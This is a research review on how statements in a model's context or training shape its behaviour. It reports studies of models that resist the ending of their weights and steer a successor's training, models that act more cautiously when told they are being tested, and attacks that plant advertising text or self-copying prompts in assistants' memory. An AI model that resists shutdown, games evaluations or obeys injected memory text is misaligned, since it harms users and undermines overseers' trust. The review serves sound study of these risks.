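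Telling a model that it is an expert is a more common technique. *Principled Personas* (2025) proposes, as a minimum standard, that a model given an expert persona in the relevant field should do at least as well as it does without one. Ideally the persona would add nothing, since a competent model shouldn't need it.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared prompts ending with "You are a world-class essayist" to prompts ending with "You are a skilled essayist", or the equivalent for another task. Both sentences have the same form and assign the same occupation, so each is a close control for the other. In paired comparisons of quality, the "world-class" output won 61.2% of the time overall, where 50% would mean no difference. It won 74.4% of the time for essays and 60.8% for grant abstracts. The smaller differences for incident reports (55.1%) and translations (54.4%)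 could be due to chance.

This pattern fits the prediction, since a writer has more freedom in an essay than in a translation, which has to match its source. But the title may also act as a request for more effort. Telling the model directly to try hard improved quality in all four tasks without assigning it any special ability. Every condition in the comparison included a persona, so the comparison doesn't show whether either title meets the standard in *Principled Personas*.

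Discouragement has a more consistent effect on models' work than encouragement. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o, tasks such as programming, creative writing and reasoning, with a short prefix before each task. One prefix began "This task is likely too difficult for you" and added that there was no point in trying hard. The models then wrote less, and another language model rated their work lower for both effort and quality. Prefixes meant to motivate, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, raised the models' ratings of their own motivation but did not consistently improve their work.

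This is the expected asymmetry between announcing failure and announcing success. The motivating prefixes are also a rough control, since they added text without consistently making the work worse. However, a prefix that presented the task as meaningless worsened the work about as much as the one that presented it as too difficult. The drop may therefore come mostly from the suggestion not to bother rather than from the claim about ability.

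### Feelings

Statements about feelings are harder to test because researchers usually measure only what the model writes about them. In Szeider's experiment, a tool described as resetting the model's internal state lowered ratings of distress, although the tool did nothing and the task stayed impossible. Claude Opus 4.5's average rating fell from 4.00 when it used the tool to 2.55 at the next step, and was still 2.67 four steps later.

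Szeider then told the models in the system prompt that their ratings should reflect only whether the task was succeeding, and that the tool's soothing language was cosmetic. If the models had only been obeying an implied instruction in the tool's description, this explicit one should have overridden it. But Grok 4's ratings still fell by 1.12 points after it used the tool, compared with 1.38 without the new instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings still fell too. Claude Opus 4.5 never used the tool under the new instruction, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a comparison.

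The description affected the models' actions as well as their ratings. Grok 4 used the soothing tool for 32% of its calls, compared with 10% for the neutral tool in the parallel runs. The difference was smaller for Claude Opus 4.5 (6.4% versus 2.0%), and GPT-5.1 used the two tools about equally often.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may simply have written what fits a story about relief, or the description may have changed some internal state that the ratings then tracked, as a placebo can change how much pain a patient feels. Whether the description fulfilled itself depends on what it is about, as Ortmann's typology would suggest. It was false as a claim about the tool, but it came true as a forecast of what the models would report. It remains untested as a claim about an internal state, because the experiment measured only outputs.

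A model's statements about its feelings also depend on formatting that contains no statement about them. A chat template is the set of markers that software puts around messages to show whose turn it is. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, gave eight open models prompts such as "What does it feel like to be you?" with and without these markers. With the template, 53% of replies contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", and 1% contained a claim of experience such as "I feel". Without it, 36% contained a disclaimer and 15% contained a claim of experience. For example, Gemma 2 9B replied that it had no feelings when the template was used, but wrote of a "ceaseless river of data flowing through me" when it was not.

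In three of the models, Maczan found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies disclaimers. Adding this pattern to runs without the template made disclaimers at least as common as they were with the template. A random pattern of the same strength had little effect in two of the models, but in Qwen 2.5 7B it lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points, and Maczan could not explain why.

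Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced where the standard denials of consciousness come from in two families of small open models. The denials were almost absent from the enormous text collections used in the first phase of training, but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. Removing the chat template brought the models' behaviour most of the way back to what it was before this later training, and no rewording of the question had as large an effect.

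The Bayesian account explains this well. The markers are strong evidence that the text is a dialogue with an AI assistant, and in such dialogues the assistant usually denies having feelings. Šekrst argues that a denial learned this way is no better evidence about a model's inner life than a learned affirmation. The same goes for a distress rating that falls because a tool's description mentions relief.

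### Can a model's description of itself come true?

A description of a model's character is self-fulfilling only if it was not already accurate, so the accuracy of such descriptions matters. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushes back. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

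When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04 on average). The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But a model's behaviour correlated just as well with its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), and better with other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). Leading models such as GPT-5.5 did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than smaller ones. The only consistent effect of naming the model as the subject was to make predictions more flattering. The models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

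A model's description of itself is therefore mostly a flattering description of AI assistants. If someone puts this description in the model's context, it could act as a declaration and make the model more like the assistant described.

Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, tried something close to this. Ten models wrote descriptions of themselves. The researchers then put each description in the system prompt of the model that wrote it and of other models, and had them answer 110 questions that offer two options, such as whether to put a rounded figure or the exact one in a headline. They measured how closely these choices resembled the author's normal choices:

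fidelity = 1 − average of JSD(pᵢ, qᵢ).

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of choosing the first option on question i in the two runs. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two runs always choose opposite options.

Giving a model its own description of itself moved it away from its normal choices. It scored 0.918 when compared with a run without the description, while two runs without any description scored 0.979. Another model's description moved it almost as far (0.926), and unrelated prose of about the same length moved it somewhat less.

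The descriptions did not make other models choose more like the model that wrote them either, at any length from 100 to 2,000 words. Prompts can control such choices, though. When the prompt listed the first model's answers, other models reproduced them with a fidelity of 0.955 to 0.960.

Models also passed assigned characters to other models through self-descriptions. Babu and colleagues gave some models a short policy, such as being cautious and deferring to consensus, and had them describe themselves while following it. These descriptions raised other models' fidelity to the assigned character by 0.185, nearly as much as the policy did (0.198). The researchers can't say exactly why this worked and ordinary self-descriptions did not, partly because a model with a policy in its prompt can draw on that policy when describing itself.

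The drop in fidelity from 0.979 to 0.918 does not rule out self-fulfilling descriptions, because such descriptions could themselves lower fidelity. Suppose a model describes itself as more cautious than it is, reads the description and then becomes more cautious. The description has come true, but fidelity falls because the model's choices have changed. Babu and colleagues measured whether choices stayed the same, not whether they came to fit the description. Researchers could test the latter by having people read each description and predict the model's choices from it. If the description fulfils itself, these predictions should be more accurate when the model has the description in its context than when it does not.

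### Statements that a model learns in training

Training can make a description of a model inaccurate in a new way, because it changes the model. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the behaviour also changed, so each model partly described what it had been before the training.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested the effects of training models on statements about what they are. They wrote five definitions of what a model means by "I". For each definition, they trained a separate version of each of five open models on 1,200 short questions and answers about what the model is, what would still count as the same model, and when it would cease to exist. They filtered out anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

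They then presented the models with two kinds of hypothetical decision. In one, a maintainer asked the model to approve ending one feature of its setup, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In the other, the model ranked which features to carry over to a second copy of the system. The table shows how the trained versions' answers differed from the original models', in percentage points.

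| What the model learned that it is | Refuses to let it end | Ranks it first to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | +45 | +74 |
| The process now running | +52 | +45 |
| Its family of models | +27 | +55 |
| Its goal | +8 | +46 |
| Its preferences | +24 | +4 |

The second column is less exact for two rows, because a running process and a family of models cannot be carried over. The models instead ranked stored memories and an archive of earlier versions, which were the closest available features.

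In 14 of 20 comparisons, training made the models more willing to give up features they had not learned to identify with, so it did not make them more protective in general. The models that identified with their weights approved their own replacement 74% of the time when an identical copy would take over and 18% of the time when an unrelated model would, which fits the definition. The original models approved 47% and 58% of the time, respectively.

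The models also tended to pass on the definition of "I" they had learned. When they could adjust a successor's training data, 67% to 88% of their responses increased the share of examples that taught this definition.

None of the training examples contained an instruction to protect anything. The models most likely learned to do this from ordinary human writing, in which people usually try to preserve what they regard as themselves. The statements therefore resemble stipulations, in that they fixed the meaning of "I" and the models' answers changed to fit it.

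The results concern answers to invented scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. One of the original models, gpt-oss-120b, declined to answer most of the questions, so its baseline for the deletion of its weights is based on 9 decisions out of 64 attempts. Hao and Ho also did not test whether a definition placed in the context would have the same effect.

Training data can imply a statement about a model without containing it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on about 340 brief reactions to everyday events. GPT-4o had written each set from the viewpoint of someone with a particular belief, such as being incapable or worthless, but the reactions almost never named the belief. On a questionnaire about other kinds of response, such as how someone copes or explains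 events, the models chose the answer that fit the belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

The effect depended on who seemed to be speaking. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 22.0 points when the reactions appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they appeared as the thoughts of a person called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. On Derrida's view of quotation, quoted words should keep some of their effect. The quoted reactions did, although the model was trained on them rather than given them in its context.

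### Can documents make a training method work?

Experiments support part of the worry that stories about treacherous AI could shape future models. Pretraining on text about misaligned AIs makes models less aligned, and adding artificial text about well-behaved AIs makes them more aligned.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has proposed using this effect deliberately. Suppose developers want a training method to give an assistant certain traits but don't know whether it will. They could write documents that describe the method and report that it worked, and train the model on them. If the model learns this as fact, it will predict that an assistant trained with the method has the traits. The model produces the assistant's words from such predictions, so the assistant will behave as if it had the traits. Having the traits just means behaving this way, so the method will have worked and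 the documents will be accurate.

Under the proposal, even a sceptical model has reason to believe the documents, because training on documents is already known to teach models facts. If the model accepts this explanation as plausible, its acceptance makes the explanation true.

The argument shows only that success would be consistent with the documents, not that it will happen. If the model instead predicts that the method will fail, the assistant will lack the traits and that prediction will be accurate too. This gives two fixed points, like the accurate forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run. Which one training reaches depends on how plausible the documents seem compared with everything else the model has read.

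A model may also fail to act on what it learns about itself. Blandfort and Pawar found little relation between models' predictions about themselves and their behaviour, so a model could learn that the assistant is honest, report this when asked, and still produce dishonest answers. Developers who checked the method by asking the model about its traits could wrongly conclude that it had worked. The method also could not provide abilities that depend on knowledge missing from the training data, because reports of success do not contain that knowledge.

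### Same knowledge, different answers

The prediction is that a statement about a model comes true only where the output depends on what the model treats as true. This risks being circular, because whenever a statement has an effect, one could say afterwards that the output must have depended on what the model treated as true. A fair test needs two measures of the same ability, one that requires knowledge and one that the model could change without gaining or losing knowledge.

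Wu and colleagues' factual questions come close to this. Some of their models had learned reactions that expressed a belief that they were incapable, and others had learned reactions that expressed a belief that they were capable. When the questions offered only ordinary answers, the two versions' accuracy differed by no more than 2.2 percentage points. When "I don't know" was also an option, the "incapable" versions chose it more often, and they chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both versions had answered correctly without it. The "incapable" versions were also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop trying after hearing that an answer was wrong.

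The belief therefore left the models' knowledge nearly unchanged but affected whether they used it, as the prediction implies. Results on a separate set of factual questions support this less clearly. Negative beliefs changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points in two of the models, but lowered it by 1.5 to 5.5 points in Qwen3-8B. Whether a model doesn't know the answer or declines to give it hardly matters to a user who sees only the replies, so "You are incapable" can come true in a conversation even when the model could have answered.

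These models had learned the belief in training, but Wu and colleagues also tried putting it in the prompt, as a single sentence or a longer description of a person. They tested four models on four tasks: stating a need, answering "I don't know", stopping after a wrong answer and giving up on hard problems. The prompts reproduced the effects of training in 14 of the 16 combinations. Both exceptions were competence tasks in Qwen3-8B. The count is somewhat inflated because it uses whichever prompt had the largest effect.

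On the questionnaire, the best prompt for each model shifted its choices towards the stated belief by 7 to 21 points. The prompt may have done this largely by making similar statements more likely. When the researchers controlled for how closely each answer resembled the text the model had read, the effect specific to the prompted belief almost disappeared, while the effect specific to the trained belief remained.

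## Which declarations produce the opposite of what they announce?

Telling a model that it is incapable can make it act that way. Other declarations may make what they announce less likely, but the evidence for this is thin. Forbidding a word sometimes makes a model more likely to use it, though the experiments that found this used models with at most about 20 billion parameters. Announcing a safety test makes many open models more cautious, so the test can misrepresent how those models normally act.

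### Failure or reversal?

MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* distinguishes counterperformativity, in which using a financial formula makes the market less like it, from ordinary misfires, in which the market merely fails to match the formula. A language model's output alone does not show which of the two has happened. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, forbids the word "Paris", and gets "Paris" anyway. If the model gives this answer 80% of the time without the ban, the ban produces the opposite of its intended effect only if the rate rises above 80%. If the rate stays at 80%, the ban has no effect, and if it falls to 60%, the ban works, but too weakly.

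The experiments used bans, which are instructions, so their results apply only by analogy to declarations such as "the answer will not contain 'Paris'". Like a ban, such a declaration names the word it rules out.

### Forbidden words

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) compared how likely Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was to produce a word with and without a ban on it. Each of the 2,500 questions had a one-word answer, such as "nails" for what a hammer drives in. One version of the prompt told the model not to use that word, and the other did not mention it.

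The model's top answer still contained the forbidden word for 624 questions. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27% of these failures, so most were not reversals. In 40%, it had lowered the probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not by enough, and in 33% it had made little difference. The ban also raised the word's probability in 13% of the successes, although the model gave a different answer.

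The effect depended on the word's initial probability. The table shows the average change in that probability, in percentage points. The last column combines failures and successes, weighted by how many there were of each.

| Probability without the ban | Failures | Successes | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | +41 (62 questions) | −2 (942) | about +1 |
| 80% or more | −19 (438 questions) | −90 (465) | −56 |

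On average, the ban worked well when the word was likely and had almost no effect when it was unlikely. But in 62 questions where the word was unlikely, naming it made it much more likely. Rana acknowledges that sorting questions by outcome exaggerates the contrast, since a question counts as a failure only if the word is likely despite the ban. The rise in those 62 questions is still a real reversal, because it comes from comparing the same question with and without the ban.

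Rana attributes these reversals to priming, or activation by mention. Another explanation is that the ban gave away the answer when Qwen was not already inclined to give it, since Rana had kept only questions for which another language model independently chose the forbidden word as the best answer. A control prompt that named the word without forbidding it would show how much mention alone contributes. A hint such as "the answer is not a colour" would show whether a ban can backfire without naming the word.

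Measurements inside the model support the view that the ban itself suppressed the forbidden word in successes and promoted it in failures. When Rana replaced the activity in the model's late layers with activity from a run without the ban, the word became up to 38 points more likely in successes and up to 15 points less likely in failures.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, studied nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. The title refers to psychology experiments in which people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one. Each prompt named a topic (such as farm animals), forbade a word (such as "sheep"), and then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In eight of the models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the ban than after the longest additions. The effect was strongest when the added text was on a related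 topic.

This is weaker evidence of reversal than it seems. The baseline for these figures was the word's probability after the longest additions, in prompts that still contained the ban. The result may therefore show only that a word becomes less likely the further back it was last mentioned. Mann and colleagues also ran prompts without a ban, but the effect sizes they tabulate are not measured against those prompts.

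GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound, whereas GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model of about the same size, showed one of the largest. Size alone does not explain the difference. Mann and colleagues suspect the reason may be that GPT-OSS-20B was trained on more artificial text.

Neither study tested a leading model, so they do not show whether the strongest models of 2026 still have this problem. Research on code generation suggests that bans can be harder to follow than other rules without backfiring. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models followed rules that matched their usual coding habits over 99% of the time, and rules that went against those habits 9.3 percentage points less often.

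### Announcing a test

The announcement "this is a test" does not make itself false, because the test takes place however the model responds. The claim at risk is "this test shows how you normally act". It is accurate only if the model behaves the same way with the announcement T as without it:

P(B | c, T) = P(B | c),

where c is the rest of the context and B is the behaviour under test, such as refusing a harmful request.

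*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested this equality with four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models received 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Every prompt began "You are a helpful AI assistant", and most versions added a note. The table shows how much each note raised the refusal rate, in percentage points.

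| Added note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A configuration tag marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal, scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

Explicitly announcing the test raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language. The refusal rate in an announced test was on average 13.8 points higher than the normal rate. The announcement would therefore make it false to claim that the test shows normal behaviour. Garg and colleagues did not put that claim in the prompt, so they did not test whether it would reduce the gap.

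The evidence from leading models is more mixed. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2. When told that someone was monitoring and evaluating the debate, the copies increased the variety of their vocabulary by 24% to 25% between the first and last rounds. When told that researchers were the audience but were not monitoring, they increased it by 17.7% and wrote longer messages. Longer texts tend to repeat more words, which may explain part of the difference. The study measured writing style and did not test safety.

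*From 8B to Frontier*, a LessWrong post, reports tests of 22 models in invented scenarios involving blackmail, espionage and murder. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other recent models misbehaved in at most 1% of runs, whether the prompt said that someone was monitoring them or that no human would review their actions. These models may be unaffected by such statements, or they may have recognised the scenarios as tests in every condition. With rates this close to zero, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

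A test can also overstate or understate how often a model misbehaves in normal use, even when the model isn't told it is being tested. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), more realistic audits produced more misaligned actions from Claude models but fewer from GPT-5.5. The less realistic audits contained blunt harmful requests that GPT-5.5 tended to obey, so its result reflects the content of the requests as well as the realism of the audits.

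### Why does the announcement change the answers?

Activation by mention does not fully explain the results on testing. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, the note about a safety team never used the words "test" or "evaluation", but it raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points more than the note about ordinary logging did.

A more likely cause is that the model's output depends on what the speaker seems to be looking for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B's written reasoning and found that the model complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when that reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of safety. This is a correlation, and the more harmful requests may have looked more like safety tests. But it fits the idea that a model produces whatever the supposed tester would count as success.

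In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that awareness of a test can make models more or less cautious. They altered three 32-billion-parameter models to make them more or less likely to reason about being tested. Reducing awareness doubled the rate at which Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks with realistic details. But increasing awareness made models carry out harmful tasks more often when the details were obviously fictitious, such as a web address containing "mock". A test can imply both that someone is judging the answer and that the answer will harm nobody.

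Other results make recognition of the speaker's aim less convincing as a complete explanation. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of requests with no added framing, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If recognising a test caused the caution, telling the models that the situation was real should not have lowered compliance too. Both statements may simply prompt the models to take the request seriously.

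A model's own statement that it faces a test also seems to have little effect on whether it refuses. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied QwQ-32B, which sometimes writes remarks like "this appears to be a test" in its reasoning. Holding 5,000 of its neurons at fixed values nearly eliminated these remarks and made the model refuse less. But the absence of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half of it occurred because the same neurons promote refusal directly.

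This finding makes similar work on leading models harder to interpret. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which suppressing features associated with fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less and misbehave more. The suppressed features may have supported good behaviour directly, as the neurons in QwQ-32B did.

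The refusals of harmless requests are overcorrections, in which a model reacts in the intended direction but too broadly. Instructions about missing tools similarly led assistants to refuse requests for reminders they could have set. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, the test announcement raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages, but by only 1.1 percentage points in English. If the announcement was meant to elicit better judgement, it had the opposite effect on these requests. The overcorrection was modest, since refusals of harmful requests rose about three and a half times as much.

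Models may still say they are being tested after being told that they are not. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models in the system prompt that they were in real use. When asked, the models still said they were in an evaluation in 15% to 55% of cases. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. The denial was weak but did not backfire, since the rates were generally lowest when the prompt included it. The question about an evaluation may also have led models to suspect one.

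### How similar are reversals in models and markets?

MacKenzie and Bamford describe three mechanisms of counterperformativity: hedging, gaming and deliberate use. Each resembles something that can happen with a language model, but only partly, because a model has no stake comparable to a trader's.

Hedging resembles activation by mention because the harm in both is a side effect. Portfolio insurance could deepen the market falls it was meant to protect against, and banning a word may make it more likely to appear, because the model has to process the word to follow the ban. But the market has a feedback loop, since each fall in price requires more sales. A ban names the word once, so a loop can begin only if the model writes the word and then reads its own output. The investors had a stake, since they were protecting their money, but this parallel depends on that less than the others do,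 because their sales followed a fixed rule.

Gaming a credit rating resembles a language model's response to an announced test. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks could download the rating agencies' software and use it to find the riskiest bundle of loans that would still get a good rating. Subprime mortgage securities later defaulted about a hundred times as often as the agency Standard & Poor's had assumed in 2006. A language model that refuses more when the prompt mentions a safety test likewise produces a result that looks better than its ordinary behaviour.

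But the banks earned fees from the gap between rating and risk, whereas a model gains nothing from a good score during a conversation. The nearest equivalent is the reward it received in training, which may have left a tendency to produce what evaluators seem to want. Baek and colleagues argue that this tendency could explain some behaviour that others interpret as scheming. Gaming the ratings also encouraged worse lending, while announcing a test to a model makes the measurement inaccurate but does not change how the model behaves in other conversations.

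The Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees all exchange-traded options in the United States, provides an example of deliberate counterperformativity. It worried that using a risk model based on the bell curve could worsen a crash. After an extreme price movement, the corporation would suddenly have to demand much larger deposits from traders' firms, which could make prices even more volatile. It therefore adopted a model that treats extreme movements as fairly likely, so that the required deposits would not jump when one occurred.

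A user who warns a model that it will make mistakes, hoping it will check its work, has a similar aim, but the model has no losses to avoid. Any extra care would have to come from its training to answer correctly. The closest result suggests such a warning would fail, since Nahum and colleagues found that a discouraging prefix made models' work worse. But that prefix also discouraged effort, so a warning that encourages checking might still succeed.

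## What can people who steer or manipulate models do with declarations?

Developers steer models largely with standing text, such as rules that the software adds to the context at the start of every session. Manipulators try to get their own text into the same context through a web page or an assistant's saved memory. Both want a few sentences to keep influencing a model's output long after they write them.

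### Which features of a standing instruction matter?

Programmers who use coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software, often put rules for the agent in a configuration file that it reads when a session starts. They share a lot of advice about these files, such as keeping them short. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested some of this advice in 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One line in the file told the agent to begin every function, a self-contained block of code, with a certain comment. Agents without the file wrote 1,669 functions and never included the comment, so any compliance in sessions with the file came from the instruction.

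McMillan varied four features of the file. The table shows the percentage of functions that began with the comment.

| Feature | Versions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position of the rule | Five places from top to bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Number of files | One, two or four | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7, 64.1 |

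None of these differences was distinguishable from chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. The data favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for the contradiction. For the other two features, the study could have missed differences of up to about 6 percentage points.

The contradiction had no effect, whereas one sentence about a mouse was enough to overturn Goworek and Dubossarsky's redefinition. This may be because the contradicting rule banned ordinary comments inside functions without mentioning the required one, so an agent could treat the required comment as an exception. McMillan suggests that a contradiction closer in wording to the rule might have more effect.

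The task made a bigger difference. The agent followed the rule in 45.1% of functions when it reorganised an existing sidebar and in 71.3% when it built a new page of statistics, although both tasks involved about the same number of functions. The tasks differed in too many ways to identify the reason. Compliance also varied between models given the same file, with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, at 54.9% and Sonnet 4.6 at 67.7%.

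The agent explicitly acknowledged the rule in about a tenth of sessions. In those sessions, it followed the rule in 72.0% of functions, compared with 62.8% in the others. Acknowledging a rule may make an agent more likely to follow it, but whatever led the agent to mention the rule may also have led it to comply.

### Does adherence last through a long session?

Compliance also fell within sessions, with the odds dropping by an average of 5.6% for each additional function. If the decline were steady, an agent that complied 75% of the time would comply 63% of the time ten functions later. The decline was uneven, though. At least half of the sessions with an omission had their first by the fourth function, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. McMillan had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it during the analysis, so it needs replication. One possible cause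 is that each function without the comment acts as a contrary example, like the inserted answers in Camassa and Shiller's experiment.

Models may follow requirements for longer than prohibitions. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had 12 models investigate a simulated software fault. Early in the conversation, the user told the model to read a policy file with eight formatting rules: three requirements and five prohibitions. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number in every reply. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule.

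The amount of text in the context predicted failures, but the number of turns alone did not. Gamage did not test why requirements lasted longer than bans. Perhaps each compliant reply adds another copy of the required phrase for the model to repeat, while complying with a ban adds no phrase to copy. The rules covered only formatting, so the results do not show whether a ban on revealing passwords would weaken the same way.

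Other studies differ on when the decline happens. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models followed instructions less as conversations grew longer, with significant drift within eight rounds. *ContextEcho* (2026), which examined long coding sessions, found drift by the first tenth of a session and a slight decrease afterwards. McMillan's early omissions fit the second pattern better. The studies measured different behaviours, so both patterns may exist.

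Sometimes a model stops following a text because the software has stopped sending it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates a personal assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automated status checks, the assistant began to refer to Paul as someone else. The software had sent the description of Paul only at the start of the session, although the conversation remained in the context.

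Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault. When the software left out the description after the first turn and ran at least one status check, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong in some way. When it sent the description every turn, none of 20 did. Restoring the description fixed all 10 sessions in which Fraile Navarro tried it. But when a conversation with a person replaced the status checks, the assistant kept speaking as Paul in all 20 sessions, even without the description. The traces the description had left in the conversation were enough to keep the assistant in that role, at least for a while.

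### Practical rules for developers

Developers should state the facts of the deployment, such as which tools the model has and when it runs. Tang and colleagues found that this prevents many empty promises when the assistant has no tools but hardly any when it has a scheduler, so promises also need a mechanism to ensure they are kept. The software could check that every "I'll remind you" comes with a call to the scheduler. McMillan recommends automatic checks for coding rules, which can reject a function that lacks a required comment however long the session has lasted.

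A developer who changes a rule should also correct the sample answers to match and remove outdated replies from the history. Mishra and colleagues' models mostly ignored new definitions when the examples kept their old labels. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) similarly advises developers to monitor the contexts of agents on long tasks, because material already in the context leads many agents to drift from their goals.

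People who steer models should also repeat important text as the context grows. Gamage reports that restating the rules restores compliance if it hasn't already fallen too far, and Serval's counting model kept counting correctly when every message included the correct number. But the repeated text has to be up to date. In Wei and colleagues' simulated office, most models carried out a cancelled promise more often when reminders still listed it.

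Replacing a ban with a requirement may also help, such as "write in full paragraphs" instead of "do not use bullet points". This is only a guess based on Gamage's results, because the experiment compared different rules, not two wordings of the same rule.

### Texts that models copy

Some texts persist in a different way, by leading a model to produce them again. Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, a 2024 study from LMU Munich, looked for such texts by repeatedly giving a model its own last output as its next input:

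xₜ₊₁ = M(xₜ).

Here xₜ is the text at step t and M is the model. A text that the model returns unchanged is a fixed point, x = M(x). The researchers also counted texts that recurred at regular intervals, but required at least four identical copies.

In tests of three small models from 15 starting points each, Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) typically began repeating itself after 13 steps, and TinyDolphin (1.1 billion) after 21. Mistral 7B lasted about 191 steps and often broke out of a repetition by changing a few words.

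In a second experiment, several models shared a small pool of texts. At each step, a randomly chosen model replaced one text with its response to that text and another from the pool. With Qwen and TinyDolphin, the responses became almost identical to the texts they replaced. They differed by about two characters because one model kept adding a space and the other a line break. One run with all three models started with passages from a declaration of human rights. More than 900 messages later, the models were discussing a mistake in the formatting code of a web page.

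Stenzel and colleagues compare these texts to self-copying molecules in the early evolution of life. But the repeated texts they print are mostly polite offers of help, and none contains a claim that the model will copy it, so they are fixed points but not self-fulfilling declarations. The copying may only show that small models repeat text when they can't generate anything new, and the study did not test larger models.

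In later work, the copying is deliberate. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes two attacks. In the first, a malicious prompt copies itself from one connected agent to another. In the second, affected agents persuade others to save a goal to memory.

### Planted recommendations

Many assistants save facts about their users and add them to the context of later conversations, which gives advertisers a reason to plant text there. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links that people had received by email. The links typically sat behind a button that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a ready-made request, which also told the assistant to remember the company as a trustworthy source. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts, and says that their success varied between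 assistants and over time.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured success directly. They hid text in documents to make assistants save a false fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. For this to influence a later conversation, three things have to happen:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved | saved) × P(used | retrieved).

The table gives percentages for false memories about preferences, beliefs and style of conversation. The last two columns count only conversations in which the memory was in the context.

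| Model | Saved | Used when relevant | Used when unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 42 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 54 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 69 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 83 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 85 | 6 |

The memory system retrieved a planted memory in 90% to 95% of conversations on a related topic and in 3% to 8% of conversations on an unrelated topic. For GPT-5.5, the probability of success in a related conversation was therefore about 50% (0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54).

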